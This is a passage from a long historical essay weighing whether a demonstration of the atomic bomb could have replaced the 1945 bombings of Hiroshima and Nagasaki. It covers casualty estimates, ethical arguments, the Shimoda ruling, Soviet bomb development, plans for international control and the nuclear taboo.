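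Historians may never settle whether the bomb or the Soviet attack did more to bring about the surrender, because the attack came less than three days after Hiroshima. A full record of Hirohito's talk with Kido on 7 August would help most. Asada would be largely right if the emperor told Kido then to accept the Potsdam terms without waiting for Moscow, and Hasegawa would be if he told Kido to wait for the Soviet answer. A reliable transcript of the midnight conference, or of what Kido said to persuade the emperor on the afternoon of the 9th, would show whether the bomb, the Soviet advance or fear of unrest mattered most. The question was still open in June 2025, when two writers on the Pacific war, in a discussion recorded by the Hoover Institution (2025), again weighed the bombings against blockade, a demonstration and waiting for the Soviet attack.

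### Whether Nagasaki added anything

The best argument for the second bomb is that it countered Toyoda's claim that the Americans could have only a few. A second explosion three days after the first suggested that they had a supply. Groves had always thought it would take two bombs, one to prove that the weapon existed and another to imply a stockpile. On 9 August Anami himself told his colleagues that the United States might have more than a hundred bombs and that Tokyo might be next.

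But Anami did not change his position, and neither did Toyoda, even though his own prediction had now failed. After the news, the three men whom the second bomb was supposed to convince still asked for the same four conditions. Hasegawa quotes the official history of Japan's Imperial General Headquarters, according to which no record treated the effect of Nagasaki seriously. Even Asada calls the second bomb unnecessary for the surrender, though he thinks it probably had "confirmatory effects", because Suzuki began to fear that the Americans would keep dropping atomic bombs instead of invading.

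The bombing of Nagasaki could still have influenced Hirohito, who did not give his decision until the early hours of 10 August. No direct evidence shows that it did, and he had already told Togo on 8 August that he wanted the war to end. From what is known, the second bomb probably changed little. The hardliners went on arguing for the war without needing to explain away either bomb, which does not fit Maddox's argument that the second was needed to stop them from explaining away the first.

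### What the surrender suggests about a demonstration

Frank is sure that a demonstration would have failed. He writes that Japan's leaders knew how hard it was to produce fissile material, so they would have responded to one explosion by asking to see two or more in a row. That is a fair inference from what Toyoda said on 7 August. But Toyoda was talking about Hiroshima, so the objection applies as much to destroying a city as to a harmless demonstration. Neither was likely to persuade the chiefs of staff. The bomb had to persuade Hirohito, Kido, Suzuki, Togo and Yonai. Historians disagree about what moved these men, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about a demonstration.

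If Asada is right, a demonstration would probably have had little effect. He thinks the destruction of a city shocked the emperor, to whom Kido had reported 130,000 casualties. An explosion over Tokyo Bay or a forest would have produced no similar report. But distance dulled the shock of the actual bombing. Kawabe, who knew more than most officers about atomic bombs, told his interrogators in 1949 that the army had not felt the full shock because Tokyo was untouched by the bomb and news of the wreckage came in gradually. As von Hippel and Yoshida note, Oppenheimer had told the Interim Committee that the visual effect of an atomic bombing would be "tremendous", but hardly anyone in Japan's government saw it. An explosion near the capital would have given Japan's leaders less to fear than the destruction of a city, but more of them would have seen it, and it is not obvious which difference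 would have mattered more.

Yonai's remark makes a demonstration look more promising. If the peace party mainly needed a reason to stop that would not humiliate the army, the weapon had to be extraordinary, but it did not have to kill anyone. Sakomizu said that the bombs helped because the armed forces could tell themselves that a supernatural power had beaten them, not a better enemy. A bomb exploded over Tokyo at night might have given them the same excuse, and it might also have frightened the public in the way that Yonai and Konoye dreaded. But the army would have found a demonstration easier to dismiss than the actual bombings, and before 9 August the peace party was not ready to use an excuse because it was still waiting for an answer from Moscow.

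Tokyo might also have taken restraint for weakness. According to Frank, Suzuki and Yonai, two of the three Council members most willing to make peace, read the relatively generous terms of the Potsdam Declaration as a sign that American resolve was already failing. They might have drawn the same conclusion if the Americans had deliberately dropped a bomb where it would do no harm.

If Hasegawa is right, Soviet entry into the war mattered more to Japan's surrender than Hiroshima did or a demonstration would have. The Scientific Panel had rejected a demonstration because it could propose none likely to end the war, but Hasegawa thinks destroying two cities would not have ended it either while the Soviet Union stayed neutral. He thinks Soviet entry without the bombs would almost certainly have brought surrender before 1 November. Bernstein, who doubts much of the rest of the case for alternatives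 to the bomb, calls surrender by then "far more likely than not" if the blockade and conventional bombing had also continued. Asada thinks Japan might have held out longer.

On that view, the most important case to consider is a demonstration shortly before the Soviet attack. Tokyo would probably have responded as it did to Hiroshima, by asking for an investigation while Togo pressed Sato for an answer. The Soviet declaration of war would then have ended the hope of mediation, and the peace party could have cited both the new weapon and the new enemy, as it could on 9 August. Whether that would have been enough depends on how much of Hirohito's urgency came from the deaths at Hiroshima. Kido's and Togo's accounts of what he said before the invasion give different impressions of this. Kido recalled him wanting to prevent "another tragedy like this", though Kido had reason to make him sound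 humane. In the passage that historians quote from Togo's memoirs, Hirohito mentioned the "new weapon" and the peace terms but not the casualties.

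## The cost of waiting and the ethics of the choice

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a demonstration would have ended the war, but it was probably low. A low chance can still be worth taking if failure would do little harm. For this choice, the deaths in a few more weeks of war across Asia are a better measure of that harm than the lives an invasion would have taken, which defenders of the bombing usually use.

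### The invasion estimates

On 18 June Truman wanted to know how many casualties to expect from the landing on Kyushu, and nobody gave him a total. Marshall read aloud a digest to Truman, Stimson and the others in which the Joint Chiefs declined to give a number because experience in the Pacific had varied so much. They instead listed American casualties (killed, wounded and missing) in recent campaigns: 31,000 on Luzon, 20,000 on Iwo Jima and nearly 42,000 at Okinawa, including the navy's losses. They saw reason to believe that casualties in the first thirty days on Kyushu would be no higher than on Luzon.

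Leahy wanted a firmer estimate. He said that the troops on Okinawa had lost 35%, and that the same rate would give a good estimate for Kyushu. Marshall put the assault force at 766,700, so a 35% loss would mean about 268,000 casualties, though the minutes do not show anyone calculating this. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, expected a total somewhere between those for Luzon and Okinawa. He reasoned that only a frontal attack had been possible on Okinawa, whereas the army could land on Kyushu on three fronts and would have room to manoeuvre.

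Historians disagree about what Truman took away from the meeting. King disputed Leahy's view almost at once, although *Hiroshima Revisited*, Wilson Quarterly's account of D. M. Giangreco's work, reports that nobody there disputed it and that everyone could see what it implied for a war that might last through 1946. Truman certainly feared heavy losses. American Heritage quotes him as hoping to prevent "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other".

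The figures grew after the war. Kuznick traces them from a 1945 War Department prediction of 46,000 deaths to Stimson's 1947 figure of a million casualties, and then to Truman's 1955 claim that Marshall had feared losing half a million American lives. By 1991 President George H. W. Bush was saying that Truman's decision had spared millions of Americans. Truman's first draft of a 1953 reply to a query about the estimates gave only a minimum of a quarter of a million casualties, which he attributed to Marshall. His staff added "as much as a million" to avoid contradicting Stimson's article.

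Kuznick's series overstates the growth because it compares deaths with casualties. In mid-June the Joint Chiefs' planners expected about 40,000 dead and 150,000 wounded in the invasion. At the same ratio, 46,000 deaths would mean some 220,000 casualties. Stimson's million was between four and five times that total, but it looks more than twenty times as large when compared with deaths alone.

Stimson may not have invented his number, since other high estimates were already in circulation. A Joint Chiefs study in April had used loss rates that implied well over a million casualties in the two planned campaigns. Herbert Hoover had warned of 500,000, though according to Burr, General Lincoln derided that estimate. *Why Were They Dropped?*, in The New Atlantis, places the historian Robert Newman with those who feared higher losses. He argues that the slaughter on Iwo Jima and Okinawa had badly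 shaken American leaders. But most of the estimates Truman heard on 18 June were much lower.

That advice was also out of date by August. Marshall had expected about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu, but Frank estimates there were at least twice as many. In a lecture for the National Churchill Museum, Frank adds that the invasion's losses would have been only a "down payment" if Japan's armed forces had refused to surrender. The Americans would then have had to defeat four to five million men, many of them overseas.

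All of this matters a great deal for deciding whether to use the bomb at all, but less for deciding whether to demonstrate it first. If a demonstration in early August had failed, there would still have been time to bomb cities before the landing.

### Deaths from week to week

People would still have died during a delay, most of them neither American nor Japanese. In American Heritage's *Counting All The Dead*, Frank estimates that about twelve million Chinese civilians died between July 1937 and August 1945, or roughly 4,000 a day. He adds 4,000 a day for other civilians, nearly all of them Asian, from December 1941. The total is 240,000 deaths a month, more than the two atomic bombs caused, and it excludes the Japanese. Writing for the National WWII Museum, he estimates 8,000 to perhaps 14,000 deaths a day, or 56,000 to 98,000 a week. A contributor to the History News Network estimates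 up to about 150,000 a week, a third of them Japanese.

Frank is right that counting only the Japanese dead leaves out most of the people who needed the war to end. His figures are less reliable for August 1945 itself. The lower one is an average over several years, and an older estimate of eight million Chinese civilian deaths would reduce the Chinese part of it to about 2,700 a day. Most of the victims died of hunger and disease, which a surrender could not stop immediately. But famine in Vietnam probably made 1945 worse than an average year in South-East Asia, and an early peace prevented some later deaths, for instance by ending Japan's seizure of a million tons of Korean rice.

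### A threshold for trying a demonstration

A simple calculation with round numbers can illustrate what these figures imply. Let N be the number of people killed by the bombings, L the deaths in each further week of war, w the number of weeks lost if a demonstration fails, and p the chance that it ends the war. Bombing at once costs N lives. Demonstrating first costs none of those lives if it works. If it fails, the war lasts w weeks longer and the bombing follows, for a total of N + wL. The expected cost of demonstrating first is therefore (1 − p)(N + wL), and this is lower than N when

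p > wL / (N + wL).

The formula assumes that a successful demonstration would have ended the war as quickly as the bombings did, and that bombing would still have ended it if the demonstration failed. The thresholds below use an N of 200,000, which is within the range of estimates for the two cities combined.

| Deaths per week of war (L) | Threshold for p, one week lost | Threshold for p, four weeks lost |
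|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 11% | 33% |
| 60,000 | 23% | 55% |
| 98,000 | 33% | 66% |
| 150,000 | 43% | 75% |

Sixty thousand deaths a week is near the bottom of Frank's range. Someone who thinks an earlier peace would have prevented fewer than half of the deaths Frank counts might use 25,000 instead. The length of the delay matters as much as the weekly toll, since the formula uses only their product. With a pause from 6 to 18 August, long enough to have two bombs ready again, the threshold would have been about 18% at 25,000 deaths a week and 34% at 60,000.

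Someone who gave a demonstration a one-in-five chance of success would therefore favour it if the delay was a week and the toll 25,000. They would narrowly oppose it if the toll was 60,000, and oppose it at either toll if the delay was a month. Frank, who is sure it would have failed, would oppose it in every case. On deaths alone, a demonstration makes sense only if it was quick or fairly likely to work. Groves's "months of effort" to assemble foreign observers would have ruled it out, at least if ending the war had to wait for them.

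The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. The most important is probably the Soviet attack, which would have come during the pause. If Hasegawa is right about its effect, Japan might then have surrendered even if the demonstration had persuaded no one. In that case, p must be the chance that the war would have ended before the bombing for any reason, which could be much higher than the chance that a demonstration alone would have ended it.

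Other omitted factors count against waiting. A failed demonstration might have made a later attack less shocking, so that it did not end the war. The Soviet army would also have advanced further. Frank, in *Choices among Weapons of Mass Destruction*, cites research in Soviet records showing about 62,000 deaths among Japanese prisoners of war taken in Manchuria, and perhaps 180,000 among interned civilians. A longer campaign or a landing on Hokkaido would have put more people under Soviet control.

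Each week of delay would also have become deadlier over time. On 11 August the American air command in the Pacific issued a new list of 219 targets that gave priority to the railways. Japan normally moved its food by sea, but its coastal shipping was close to collapse and the 1945 rice harvest was failing, so the country was coming to depend on trains. Frank thinks destroying the railways could have endangered millions of people. In 1946 the occupation authorities needed them to distribute the 594,000 tons of emergency food that kept Japan from mass starvation. The formula assumes that every week is equally deadly, so it would badly understate the deaths from a delay that lasted into the autumn.

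Finally, the sum treats every death alike, whoever died and whoever did the killing. Many philosophers reject that assumption.

### Killing the innocent to save others

The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought no calculation of this kind could justify the bombing. She wrote the pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* after the university decided in 1956 to give Truman an honorary doctorate. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. By "innocent" she meant those who were neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight. She was not a pacifist, and she accepted attacks on military targets that would predictably kill some civilians nearby. But the Interim Committee had meant to impress the inhabitants, and the planners had aimed at the city centre, so the deaths at Hiroshima were part of the means.

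She conceded that the bombing had probably saved a great many lives under the conditions of the time, but she argued that the Allies had created those conditions by demanding unconditional surrender. She thought that a government that insists on a total victory achievable only by terrible means cannot then claim that it had to use them.

Japan's mobilisation complicates Anscombe's distinction. In the spring of 1945 the government declared nearly all males aged 15 to 60 and females aged 17 to 40 to be members of a volunteer fighting corps, without giving them uniforms. Frank argues that this makes it hard to say who in Hiroshima was a civilian. The mobilisation would certainly have made an invasion deadlier. But Anscombe's test is what people were doing, so the decree alone did not make a schoolteacher a soldier, and it did not cover young children.

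In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allows one exception to the rule against attacking civilians, which he calls supreme emergency. It requires a danger that is both imminent and extraordinary, such as a Nazi victory over Britain in 1940. Walzer thought Japan posed no such danger in 1945. He also denied that the toll of an invasion was the right comparison, because the United States did not need to conquer Japan completely. He regarded Japanese expansion as a more ordinary kind of aggression than Nazism. The Allies had to defeat it, but they did not necessarily have to overthrow the whole regime. In his view, they therefore owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation before using the atomic bomb.

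Frank's figures weaken Walzer's comparison with Nazism. An empire whose war had killed some seventeen million civilians outside Japan is hard to call ordinary, and the people still living under its occupation might have considered their emergency supreme. The exchange between Togo and Sato also makes it doubtful that negotiation would have made much progress in July. Walzer could still make a weaker argument, that the Americans should have offered the clause on the emperor and found out whether Tokyo would respond before claiming that no decent alternative existed.

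John Rawls, who served as an infantryman in the Pacific, reached a similar verdict in *50 Years after Hiroshima* (1995). He called both the fire raids on Japanese cities and the atomic bombings great wrongs. He argued that a democracy at war must respect the human rights of enemy civilians, who do not choose the war, and must fight in a way that shows what kind of peace it wants. It may weigh means against ends only within those limits. Like Walzer, he allowed an exception for extreme crisis but thought the United States never faced one with Japan. He also blamed Truman for a failure of statesmanship, because a statesman must look beyond the anger of the moment to the peace that will follow. Rawls thought Truman had a duty to try to change public opinion about unconditional surrender, though Truman had felt unable to change it.

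Wilson Miscamble, a historian and Catholic priest, defends Truman in *The Most Controversial Decision* (2011). He argues that every option open to Truman involved large numbers of innocent deaths, that the bombs ended the war sooner than the alternatives would have, and that Truman chose the least evil option. He challenges critics to say what they would have done instead. Much of the material for this challenge comes from Frank, who writes that a bigger Soviet role would have meant more deaths in captivity and that an American blockade would have worked by starving civilians. Critics who object to the bomb because it killed civilians therefore cannot easily recommend a blockade.

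Anscombe can reply consistently, because her principle also forbids starving civilians. Under it, the Allies could only have attacked military targets and offered terms, and they would have had to accept the result even if more people died. Miscamble finds that unacceptable in a leader responsible for ending a war. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether Japan would have accepted terms, but better evidence would not remove it, because someone who agrees with Anscombe would condemn the bombing even if Miscamble were right about all the numbers.

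### Whether an unlikely demonstration was still owed

The United States might have had a duty to try a demonstration even if it was unlikely to work, because people who plan to kill civilians deliberately may owe them a serious attempt to avoid it. If each death by deliberate attack counts as k deaths from delay, the threshold becomes wL / (kN + wL). If k is 5 and the war kills 60,000 people a week, the threshold falls from 23% to about 6% for a delay of one week, and from 55% to 19% for a delay of four weeks. No one can say what k should be, but anyone who thinks deliberate killing is several times worse than failing to prevent deaths should accept that a quick demonstration was worth trying, even with a fairly low chance of success.

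Frank would presumably resist giving k any value above one. He insists that all the dead share a common humanity, and a Chinese villager who died in the extra week had done no more to deserve it than a child in Hiroshima. But responsibility for the two deaths does differ. Japan's government, which was prolonging the war, would have borne most of the responsibility for the villager's death, while the United States would have been directly responsible for the child's.

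Under Anscombe's principle, a failed demonstration would not have made it permissible to bomb the city afterwards, so a demonstration could not serve as a required first step. Walzer's argument gives it more of a role, since a demonstration together with an offer of terms would have been a form of negotiation. His reasoning also supports the warning that Bard wanted, which would have delayed the bombing by only two or three days. By the formula, a warning that caused a three-day delay, at 60,000 deaths a week, would need only an 11% chance of success.

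Wellerstein raises a different objection. He doubts that the United States could have shown the world an apocalyptic weapon, announced that it had so far chosen not to kill anyone with it, and then used it to kill tens of thousands of people. He thinks this would have looked like blackmail or plain terrorism. By demonstrating the bomb first, American leaders would also have admitted that it was more than just another weapon, and using it would then have looked like crossing a line.

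This objection is persuasive as a point about appearances, and it may help explain why officials did not pursue a demonstration, but it is weak as a moral argument. The United States made much the same threat anyway, in the Potsdam Declaration and again after Hiroshima, when Truman warned Japan's leaders to expect further destruction from the air unless they accepted the terms. Truman made the threat credible by destroying a city, whereas a demonstration would have given Japan's leaders a chance to yield beforehand. Even if threatening to kill civilians is blackmail, killing them before making the threat explicit is hardly better.

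If bombing a city after a demonstration would have been so embarrassing, Tokyo might also have guessed that the Americans would hesitate, making the demonstration less likely to succeed. The Franck committee, which wanted wide approval before any attack, would probably have welcomed the hesitation. Szilard's later view, that threatening violence was as immoral as using it, is closer to Wellerstein's objection, but it is an argument against both the bombing and the demonstration.

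### The Shimoda judgment

One court has ruled on whether the bombings were lawful. In 1955 Ryuichi Shimoda, who had lost four daughters and a son at Hiroshima, and four other survivors sued the Japanese government for damages. They could not easily sue the United States because Japan had waived its citizens' claims in the 1951 peace treaty, and they argued that Japan owed them compensation for this. Mizukawa (2025), in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, notes that the case took about eight and a half years and that one of the five died before it ended.

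On 7 December 1963 the Tokyo District Court (1963) found that the bombings had violated international law but rejected the claim. No treaty specifically governed air war in 1945, so the judges relied on the Hague Conventions of 1907, which covered bombardment by land and naval forces, and on draft rules for air warfare from the 1920s that had never come into force. They held that a city counts as defended only if it is resisting an attempt by nearby troops to capture it, and that in an undefended city an air force may bomb military targets but not the whole area indiscriminately. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far from any front, and a weapon of that power would have had the effect of indiscriminate bombing even if the crews had aimed it at a military target.

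The survivors lost because, in the court's view, individuals could not claim damages under international law, and sovereign immunity prevented them from suing the United States in a national court. They therefore had no rights for Japan to give away, so the finding of illegality did not decide the result. The finding bound no other country, but it has still had influence. Morita (2023), in *Illegality of nuclear weapons continues to be questioned 60 years after ruling*, calls the judgment the first to declare the bombings illegal and says it can be seen as a foundation of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

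Under the court's reasoning, a demonstration beforehand would probably have made no difference to the legality of the bombings, because it would not have turned Hiroshima into a defended city or made the bomb less indiscriminate. By the same reasoning, the fire raid on Tokyo and Japan's own raids on the Chinese city of Chongqing would be unlawful, so the judgment does not support the idea that the atomic bombings were a unique departure from otherwise lawful conduct.

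### What the public thinks

American Heritage reports that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll of August 1945, with little difference by age, sex or class. In the same poll, half opposed using poison gas. Truman had kept Roosevelt's policy of using gas only in retaliation, even when Marshall proposed using it against Japanese troops holding out in caves. Frank suggests that the refusal to use gas first was the one strong moral barrier left in 1945, and that senior officials might have reconsidered using the bomb if scientists had told them that radiation could sicken and kill people much as gas did.

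Approval has since fallen considerably. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said the bombings were justified, compared with 14% of Japanese. In 2025, 35% of Americans told Pew the bombings were justified, 31% said they were not, and 33% were unsure. Part of the drop may come from a change in survey method, since people are more likely to say they are unsure when offered that answer.

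Few pollsters have asked about a demonstration. Elmo Roper did so for *Fortune* in the autumn of 1945. Just over half of Americans endorsed bombing the two cities, and nearly a quarter wished the United States had dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. Only about one in seven would have dropped the first bomb on an unpopulated area. When Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino repeated the question in 2015, nearly a third chose the demonstration, slightly more than chose bombing the two cities (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017).

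## Whether restraint in 1945 would have slowed the arms race

Americans who told pollsters they preferred a demonstration were presumably thinking of Japan, but the Franck committee was thinking more about the Soviet Union. It claimed that a surprise attack on a city could destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons, and that without such control other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

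### A forecast that came true

Vannevar Bush and James Conant had given Stimson a similar estimate to the committee's in September 1944, telling him that other countries could catch up within four years, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern the bomb. Groves expected the Soviet Union to take much longer. In 1948 he still compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and he thought that low-grade Soviet ore would be unusable without a "revolution in extraction techniques".

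Groves was partly right about uranium. David Holloway, a leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. But a Soviet team had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany that spring, which saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Franck and colleagues had pointed out that Moscow could also look for ore in its sphere of influence.

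The forecast was still partly lucky. The committee expected Soviet physicists to work out how to build a bomb from their own knowledge, but they copied the American plutonium bomb from stolen information. Holloway thinks they could have built one without it, though more slowly. The project also suffered delays. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had at first promised a bomb in 1947, but trouble with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year. The committee's second estimate, that rivals would draw level in eight to ten years, is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of the powerful American type in November 1955, three years after the United States, but still had far fewer weapons.

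### What Stalin knew and what he ordered

Spies had already told Moscow about the bomb, so Stalin did not need a demonstration to learn that it existed. In October 1941, a spy passed Moscow a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible. Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and German troops were approaching the capital, so nobody acted on it. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Agents also told Moscow that the Americans would test it on 10 July 1945 and expected a yield of 5 kilotons.

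It is less clear whether Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb. An article about Holloway's history of the project (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995) states that Fuchs had reported an intention to use it on Japan if the test succeeded. Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Soviet intelligence knew this. Either way, he believes Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise.

The Soviet project was modest before Hiroshima. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. He told Kurchatov in January 1946 to work "on a Russian scale" and not to spare expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium, in a country that had lost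 26 or 27 million people in the war.

A demonstration might have started the arms race in earnest, as the sequence of events suggests the bombing of Hiroshima did. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam recalled Stalin saying there, before any city had been bombed, something to the effect that the Soviet bomb project would have to go faster. Observers at a demonstration would have reported an explosion about four times as powerful as Stalin's agents had predicted. The Franck committee had foreseen this danger, so it advised secrecy if international control could not be achieved.

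The Soviet record gives that neglected advice some support. Stalin had good intelligence on the bomb for years but treated it as a minor matter until the Americans used it, so the Soviet project might have stayed small for longer if they had not. The delay would probably have been short, because the agents who reported the planned test could also have reported its success.

### Whether an offer could have changed his mind

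Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr's idea that the bomb could be the basis for cooperation, but ended it unconvinced. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. He still thinks Truman should have spoken openly at Potsdam, told Stalin that each side knew of the other's work, and proposed talks on how to handle the weapon after the war. This might have reduced what Holloway calls the "poisonous legacy" of the bomb for relations between the two countries. But he recognizes that it could have failed, because Stalin might have heard only that the Americans had a weapon he lacked.

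How the bomb was first used does seem to have affected US-Soviet relations. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deprive it of gains in the Far East and make it easier to handle in Europe. Stalin became less willing to agree to Western terms, since any concession would have shown that the pressure worked. Byrnes had told Szilard to expect the opposite. The Franck committee was therefore right that a surprise attack would harden Soviet attitudes, but a gentler introduction would not necessarily have produced a treaty. Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, a review of a book by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, concludes that Stalin would have refused to hand his weapons to an international authority whatever tactics Washington chose.

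The one good reply from Bohr's supporters is that nobody tried his approach. Holloway found that Washington and Moscow had no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. They talked only about setting up a United Nations commission to discuss it. By the time the United States made an offer, it had used two bombs and was building more, and the alliance was breaking down.

### The plans for international control

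The first detailed American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, by then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of its March 1946 report. The report was based on the view that inspectors alone could not stop a state from cheating, so it proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Anyone else found operating such a mine or plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

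The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no state would be left with all of them. National power stations could use fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report admitted that a skilled state might reverse this, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the report relied too heavily on a speculative idea. The United States would hand over its plants and materials in stages, and could keep making bombs until the authority existed.

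Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it in ways that made Soviet acceptance less likely. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch's presentation five days later with a plan of his own.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
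|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | International ownership of mines and dangerous plants | International management of dangerous plants; private firms could mine and refine | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| First steps | The authority takes over in stages | A survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| Violations | Plants spread among states to limit the advantage of a breakdown | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes offenders under its own law; the veto remains |

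Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that Baruch's first step required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and the state of its research, the only two things it had to bargain with, before the United States decided whether to continue. The Gromyko plan had the opposite fault. It would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone could check the others. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although critics noted that it would hardly matter, because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, with or without a vote.

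Documents from Stalin's papers show that he followed the talks closely. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway reports that a Soviet scientific adviser complained in October that his side looked as if it opposed all verification. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies on 9 November. Holloway reads this as an effort to make the Soviet alternative look coherent and to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly. At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

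Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to defeat international control. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin thought vital to his security. The United States, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe list five very different histories in which control might have worked, including one with equal military power on both sides and one with a much less expansionist Soviet Union. None of the five is a demonstration in place of Hiroshima. They concede that they had far less evidence about Soviet policy than about American policy.

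Their account is also relevant to Arthur Compton's argument that only a ruined city would persuade governments to give up some sovereignty. Fear of atomic war helped make international management of dangerous atomic plants, a radical proposal for its time, official American policy in 1946, but it did not make either government accept a risk to its own security.

### Bikini, a demonstration with foreign guests

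On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch presented his plan, the United States set off an atomic bomb in front of observers from the countries discussing the plan. The Navy wanted to learn what atomic bombs did to warships, and assembled more than ninety target vessels at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, after moving its 167 inhabitants away. The invitation, printed in the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Representatives* (1946), allowed each member of the UN atomic commission to send two officials and one journalist. Eleven foreign countries sent observers. The tests were covered by 168 journalists, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025).

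The Soviet officials were Semyon Alexandrov, a geologist responsible for uranium, and Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist. A reporter from the newspaper *Red Fleet* came with them.

The first test, Able, did not impress the reporters who watched it. National Security Archive (2016) records that the bomb, a 23-kiloton weapon of the Nagasaki type, missed its aiming point by several thousand feet. It sank five ships and damaged about forty. The reporters, watching from 20 miles away, more than three times as far as the control shelter at Trinity, felt no shock wave and treated it as nearly a dud. A secret military evaluation found that radiation would have killed everyone aboard ships within a mile, but the reporters could not see that. The second test, Baker, on 25 July, threw up a column of water more than a mile high and left the surviving ships so radioactive that the Navy had to abandon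 its attempt to clean them.

The guests drew different lessons. A Canadian observer regretted that people were playing down the bomb, because he thought fear of it was pushing nations to cooperate. A British member of parliament worried that the publicity would leave the public blasé. Alexandrov told an American scientist that the purpose was "to frighten the Soviets". He said the Soviets were "not afraid" and that their planes could easily bomb American cities. When others on the ship said the United States had offered to destroy its bombs under the Baruch plan, the Soviet observers replied that they did not believe it. The Soviet press presented the results as a disappointment.

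Film of the tests seems to have impressed diplomats more than the first explosion impressed the reporters. Time described delegates at the Paris peace conference leaving a screening in silence. A Belgrade newspaper called the screening a threat.

The Soviet government also learned something practical from the invitation. *Operation Crossroads at 70* (Wellerstein, 2016) reports, from Russian documents, that Meshcheryakov wrote a 110-page report, which Beria summarised for Stalin. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, Meshcheryakov watched from a few kilometres away. Beria, who never fully trusted his scientists, drove up afterwards to ask him whether it had looked like what he had seen at Bikini.

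The Bikini explosions are a poor test of the Franck committee's proposal. The world had known for almost a year what an atomic bomb could do to a city, so another explosion revealed little. The committee had also wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it in war and to offer to renounce it. By the time of the Bikini tests, the United States had used the bomb twice in war and was still producing more. Although Wellerstein estimates that the two tests consumed about a fifth of the American stockpile, an observer could reasonably take them for a show of strength. Some American advisers intended them as one. Conant argued that the Russians were more likely to agree to control if the United States kept building bombs.

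All these differences made a friendly response less likely in 1946 than it would have been in 1945. But Alexandrov's reaction also came from a distrust of American motives that predated 1946, and Soviet observers in 1945 would have had the same reasons to collect technical information. Showing them that the bomb worked would not have proved that the United States would give it up.

### Whether the taboo needed Hiroshima

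Some defenders of the bombing argue that the horror of two destroyed cities has kept anyone from using nuclear weapons since. If so, restraint in 1945 might have led to a worse first use later, with bigger bombs and perhaps on both sides. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to a demonstration, doubt that non-use would have created an equally strong taboo. They also doubt that it would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia.

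The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has done most to show that a taboo exists. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) she argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. She looks at what officials said in private. If they complained that moral feeling or world opinion stood in their way, a norm was affecting them, even if they did not share it.

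The Korean War of 1950 to 1953 is Tannenwald's most useful case, because the United States came close to defeat by China, which had no bomb. On 30 November 1950 Truman told reporters that the United States was actively considering using the bomb, but that he did not want to see it used on innocent people. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. Truman sent nine bombs to the Pacific the next spring but never used them. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was more willing to use the bomb. In March 1953 he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed. That remark is strong evidence for her argument, since neither man had any reason to invent an obstacle he resented.

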